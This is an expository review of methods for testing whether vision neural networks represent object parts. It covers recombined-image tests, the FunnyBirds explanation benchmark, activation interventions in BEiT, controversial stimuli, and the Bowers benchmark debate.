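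A more flexible matcher can get the same sets right as the part-based model without representing a head. Suppose it stores one heavily blurred dog instead of 20 sharp ones. After blurring, a poodle's head and a Labrador's head are both lumps at the front, so the matcher might score 9 for the intact dogs, 3 for the rearranged ones and 8 for the recombined ones. A network that has learned from thousands of dogs could easily work like this.

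Cutting the dogs in different places helps to tell these two models apart. The experimenter makes a fourth set, again with pieces from four dogs in their usual places, but cuts through the middle of parts instead of at the joints. A leg might now have one dog's thigh and another dog's paw. The total length of the cuts and the width of the gaps are the same as when the cuts are at the joints.

The blurred template still scores about 8, because every region contains roughly what it should. In the part-based model, each detector now receives a mismatched part. If its responses halve, the parts contribute 2.5 points instead of 5, and the total drops from 10 to 7.5. Both models still classify the image as "dog", so the experimenter has to compare their scores, not just their accuracy. The part-processing index also compares natural with unnatural cuts, but it uses distances inside a network, which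 may have little to do with the label.

A network could still produce the expected results on all four sets by combining a blurred template with separate detectors for heads and legs. Its score would fall when pieces were out of place and when a cut damaged a head. But it would not represent how the head and trunk fit together, and its detector for dogs' legs might be useless for horses. To test whether a model reuses part detectors across animals, experimenters could teach it to recognise an unusual kind of leg on dogs and check whether it then recognises that leg on horses. They could also look for a shared detector inside the network.

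### Birds with removable parts

Cutting up photographs leaves gaps and mismatched edges. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided both by rendering artificial birds from three-dimensional models. Every bird has the same plain body, to which a program attaches one of 4 types of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings. This gives 2,592 combinations, 50 of which serve as species. The program also varies the viewpoint and lighting and adds objects to the background. It produced 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

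The program removes a beak by rendering the scene again without it, so the image shows whatever was behind the beak. In a photograph, an experimenter would have to paint over the beak, and a network might respond to the painted patch. Some networks seem to have done this when they labelled photographs with circular covers "clock". Removing the beak by rendering still changes the image's statistics slightly, because the bird covers less of the image and has fewer edges.

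Hesse and colleagues therefore included birds with missing parts in the training. In half of the training images, they removed between zero and five parts at random, and they counted every species with all the remaining parts as a correct answer. This gave the networks practice with beakless birds. Because removal didn't depend on the species, a missing beak was not evidence for or against any species.

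This solution rewards a network for using whichever parts remain, whereas a network that had seen only complete birds might rely on the beak alone. The results therefore describe networks trained this way, and ordinary networks may depend on parts differently.

### Scoring an explanation against the parts

Hesse and colleagues built the birds mainly to score explanations. For each part, they compare the importance that the explanation assigns to it with the fall in the species' score when they remove it. Their measure of correctness is

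$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the two for image $n$. The measure is 1 if the explanation always puts the parts in the right order, 0 if it always reverses them, and 0.5 if there is no relation. Suppose the true order is beak, wings, tail, eyes, feet, and an explanation swaps the first two. Then $\rho$ is 0.9, and that image counts as 0.95.

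Completeness combines four checks. The first three test whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the species, whether the network's answer stays the same when only those parts remain, and whether it changes when they are removed. The fourth penalises an explanation for highlighting parts or background objects whose removal lowers the network's score by less than 5%. It has as much weight as the other three combined, because otherwise an explanation that highlighted everything would score highly.

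Contrastivity measures whether an explanation changes with the species whose score it explains. Suppose a bird shares its beak and tail with species A and its wings and feet with species B. The explanation of the score for A should give more weight to the beak and tail, and the explanation of the score for B should give more weight to the wings and feet.

The table shows 6 of the 24 combinations of network and explanation that Hesse and colleagues tested. Integrated gradients is a heat-map method that adds up gradients as a blank image gradually changes into the real one, and Chefer LRP is a heat-map method for transformers. The last column is the average of the three before it.

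| Network | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Its own heat map | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet | Its own prototypes | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

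A correctness of 0.24 corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.52, so removing the parts that ProtoPNet's display credited most tended to matter least. Some of this mismatch may come from converting boxes into scores for parts, and Hesse and colleagues advise caution when comparing different kinds of explanation. But they also found more direct evidence of a problem, since only 510 of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet highlighted in test images touched the same kind of part as the matching prototype. About 26% touched no part at all, and 18.5% contained four or five parts.

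BagNet's heat map adds up to exactly the score that decides the label, yet its correctness is only 0.76. Correctness can be lower because removing a tail also changes neighbouring squares that overlap it, and because the order of parts is unstable when several matter about equally. A faithful explanation can evidently score well below 1, so the vision transformer's 0.74 is better than it looks.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing parts one at a time also has a built-in limit, because it assumes the network processes each part separately. Removing two parts together would show whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects, the same test used with covered photographs.

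The birds can't be used to test whether a network uses the arrangement of parts, though, because the species differ only in which parts they have. BagNet identified nearly all of them. Adding species that have the same parts in different places would make the dataset a clean version of the test with the dogs.

### Intervening inside a network

Removing a leg from a picture affects everything a network computes from that region. To test whether the network represents legs separately, experimenters can leave the picture unchanged and alter the network's internal activity instead. They first need a candidate for the leg representation, such as a group of units that respond to legs in many images. They then disable it, preferably by setting its activity to the average value, because zero might be as abnormal an input for later layers as a grey patch is for early ones.

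If the group represents legs and the network reuses it, disabling it should lower the scores for both dogs and horses when their legs are visible. The scores for fish should stay the same, and so should the score for a dog whose legs are behind a wall. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units shouldn't produce this pattern.

Swapping activity is a more specific test. Experimenters could run a network on images of a greyhound and a dachshund, and copy the candidate's activity from the first run into the second. The network should then treat the dachshund as a dog with long legs, without changing its answers about the head. They could also move the same activity to a different position. If the network uses the relation between legs and trunk, this should lower the score for "dog".

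Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, intervened on an earlier step, the one that determines which side of an edge belongs to the object. They used BEiT, a vision transformer that learned to fill in hidden squares of images by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes. They drew 10,000 darts (four-sided shapes with a notch) and hid the notch in each. BEiT could either restore the notch or fill it in to make a triangle. It strongly favoured the triangle, much as people tend to see convex regions as objects.

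Each layer of BEiT contains several attention heads, which gather information from other squares and add their outputs to a shared running total. Arnold and Gröbner could therefore calculate how far a head's output $o$ directly favours each completion:

$$\text{preference} = (o^{\top}W)_{\text{black}} - (o^{\top}W)_{\text{white}}$$

Here $W$ converts the output into scores for the visual codes. Black codes make a triangle and white codes restore the notch. The running total stayed close to zero until the last layer, where it moved towards the triangle. But one head in the first layer pushed slightly towards the triangle, while a head in a later layer pushed the other way.

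Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied the output of the first-layer head by 0.3. BEiT's predictions shifted towards the notch, and its reconstructions restored it. Because the head's direct effect was small, most of its influence must have passed through later layers that used its output. Calculating direct preferences alone would have underestimated this influence, which is a good reason to intervene as well.

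The intervention changed the predicted behaviour, but Arnold and Gröbner measured its effects only on darts, so the head may also influence much else. In their images, a triangle always meant more black, so the head might promote black squares instead of convex shapes. Testing white darts on a black background would distinguish these possibilities. They also tried several heads with multipliers from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, or 41 settings per head, so the effect of the chosen setting should be confirmed on new shapes.

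The head may affect whether a network can find parts, even though it doesn't represent a part itself. Inward bends usually mark the borders between parts, so a network that fills them in could lose those borders. Researchers could test this by weakening the head and seeing whether BEiT becomes better at separating an animal's legs from its body.

### Models with known mechanisms

A test should give the right result for models that experimenters already understand. BagNet can't relate distant regions, so if it appeared to depend on the arrangement of a dog's head and tail, something would be wrong with the images. A simple template matcher and a compositional network with built-in part detectors could also serve as references. Disabling the compositional network's wheel detectors should lower its scores for cars and bicycles but not for boats. If a method can't detect that drop, its failure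 to find parts in another network is only weak evidence that the network has none.

A control of this kind exposed a weakness in representational similarity analysis, a popular way to compare networks with brains. Researchers show the same images to a network and an animal, and for each they calculate the distance between the responses to every pair of images. The similarity score is the correlation between the two lists of distances.

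*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs containing a small patch of pixels whose position indicated the category. The network learned to classify the photographs by the patches. When categories that produced similar responses in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys also had patches close together, the network was as similar to that cortex as networks trained on ordinary photographs were.

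This result shows that a network can get a high similarity score while recognising objects in a way that no monkey would. The experimenters chose the positions to produce it, so it doesn't show how often such matches occur by accident.

### Images on which two models disagree

Known mechanisms help to validate a test, but they don't show which images will best separate two models. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used the models themselves to find such images. Suppose model A should see a 7 in an image and model B a 3. If $p_A(7)$ is the probability that A assigns to the image containing a 7, the controversy score is

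$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

If A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.10 for a 3, and B gives 0.85 for a 3 and 0.20 for a 7, the four values are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, so the score is 0.80. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues treated images with scores of at least 0.75 as sufficiently controversial. People can't agree with both models about such an image, so their answers always count against at least one.

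The first experiment compared nine models that recognise handwritten digits. Golan and colleagues selected 20 images for each of the 36 pairs of models, added 100 ordinary digits, and asked 30 people to rate how likely each image was to contain each digit. The second experiment compared seven models that sort small photographs into ten categories, using 420 controversial images, 60 ordinary ones and two groups of 30 people.

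Many images that two ordinary classifiers labelled differently looked like nothing to people, which counted against both models. The best predictor of people's ratings of digits was a model that learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. For photographs, it was a network trained both to label images and to learn which images are probable. But no model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

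The ranking also depended on the images. On ordinary digits, the winning model did worse than the standard classifiers, and on ordinary photographs a VGG-16 did best. If Golan and colleagues had used only ordinary images, they would have reached a different conclusion about which models resemble people.

These experiments didn't concern parts, but the method would suit the problem of the blurred template. A program could search for a picture that a part-based model labels "dog" and a blurred-template matcher labels "horse", perhaps by giving a dog's parts unusual proportions. The search should stay close to realistic pictures, because we would learn little about how people recognise dogs from their responses to near-random noise. The method can compare only existing models, so the one that best matches people's responses may still be wrong.

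### Controlled experiments and benchmarks

The experiment with pixel patches is part of a broader argument by Bowers and colleagues, who dispute the claim that deep neural networks are the best models of human vision. Their argument drew many replies in the same journal. The claim they dispute rests largely on how well networks classify photographs and predict people's errors and brain activity. The Brain-Score benchmark averages networks' predictions over all the images in a dataset, even when the original experimenters varied something specific, such as whether the images were line drawings or photographs.

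Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock although the two work differently. They argue that finding out why a prediction succeeds requires experiments that change one factor at a time. They also question how stable the scores are, because one network ranked in the top 10 on one dataset for the first visual area of the cortex and outside the top 110 on another.

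Schrimpf et al. (2020) had already argued for benchmarks. In their view, a fully specified model makes clear predictions that data can contradict, and repeatedly testing models against all experimental results eliminates the less accurate ones. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) complain that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative models, and warn that modelling one phenomenon at a time would fragment the field.

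Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, argue that researchers need not choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments, because both test a model's predictions. Controlled experiments can answer precise questions but depend on the assumptions of the theory behind them. Large collections of natural images are more realistic but may not distinguish between rival mechanisms. Golan and colleagues add that neural networks can in principle implement any computation, so the failures of particular networks don't refute the whole approach. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, expect better data and learning algorithms to improve the networks.

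Bowers and colleagues answered in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, where DNN stands for deep neural network. They deny that they want to abandon networks, and they accept that both kinds of study involve prediction, but they argue that a controlled experiment also tests an explanation of why the prediction holds. They reject the demand that every serious model be able to process photographs. Their example is JIM, a network based on Biederman's theory, which handles only simple line drawings but accounts for people's sensitivity to how parts relate to the whole.

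Bowers and colleagues have the better argument on the question of whether a model uses parts, because all three computations can predict the same labels for ordinary photographs. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives an example of a network that seems to do as well as people until someone swaps what was above with what was below. People then change their classification and the network doesn't, a difference that accuracy on unaltered images would not have revealed.

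But a model that can't process photographs also leaves a large gap, since it can't explain how anyone gets from the pixels of a real dog to its parts. The four sets of dog images are both photographic and controlled, so researchers who used them wouldn't have to choose between the two. Wichmann and Geirhos also argue against choosing one standard. They want models that both predict and explain, and they doubt that a single rank can adequately describe a model.

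In practice, the two sides have moved closer together. Biscione and colleagues report that Brain-Score now includes stimuli from psychological experiments, including three that are also in *MindSet*. They also cite Malhotra and Bowers's finding that the benchmark's predictions for two visual areas depend more on scene backgrounds than on objects. Adding controlled stimuli will help only if the benchmark reports the conditions separately, because an average over intact and rearranged dogs would hide the difference between them.

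### Whether behaviour can settle the mechanism

A more general objection is that behaviour can never establish which mechanism produced it, because different mechanisms can always produce the same answers. In a commentary printed with the article by Bowers and colleagues, Walter Veit and Heather Browning note that different causal mechanisms can produce the same biological ability. In the extreme case, a program could store the right answer for every image in an experiment and look each one up.

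The objection is correct about any fixed set of images, but it is weaker when experimenters can generate new ones. Twenty dogs with four pieces each give 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 combinations, only 20 of which are the original dogs. Suppose a model has seen only those 20 and correctly labels 200 recombined dogs drawn at random. The experimenter can then be 95% confident that it would correctly label at least 98.5% of all the combinations. A list of 20 complete dogs can't explain that accuracy. The model must have some general way of treating new combinations, even if it is only a blurred template, and further tests can narrow down what it is.

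The level of detail at which one describes the mechanism also matters. Two networks could both use part-based computation even if they store information about legs in different layers and combine it with different arithmetic. An experimenter can establish this without knowing every connection, just as one can establish that a program sorts names alphabetically without knowing which computer it runs on.

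Behavioural tests are weakest at showing whether a network reuses its representation of a part, because a network with separate but equivalent detectors for dogs' legs and horses' legs would give the same answers as a network with one shared detector. Disabling a candidate detector could distinguish the two cases, since damage to a shared detector should affect recognition of both animals, but experimenters must first find the candidate. A network might spread its representation of legs over thousands of units that also encode other things, and a search for a group of units dedicated to legs would then find nothing even though the network used parts.
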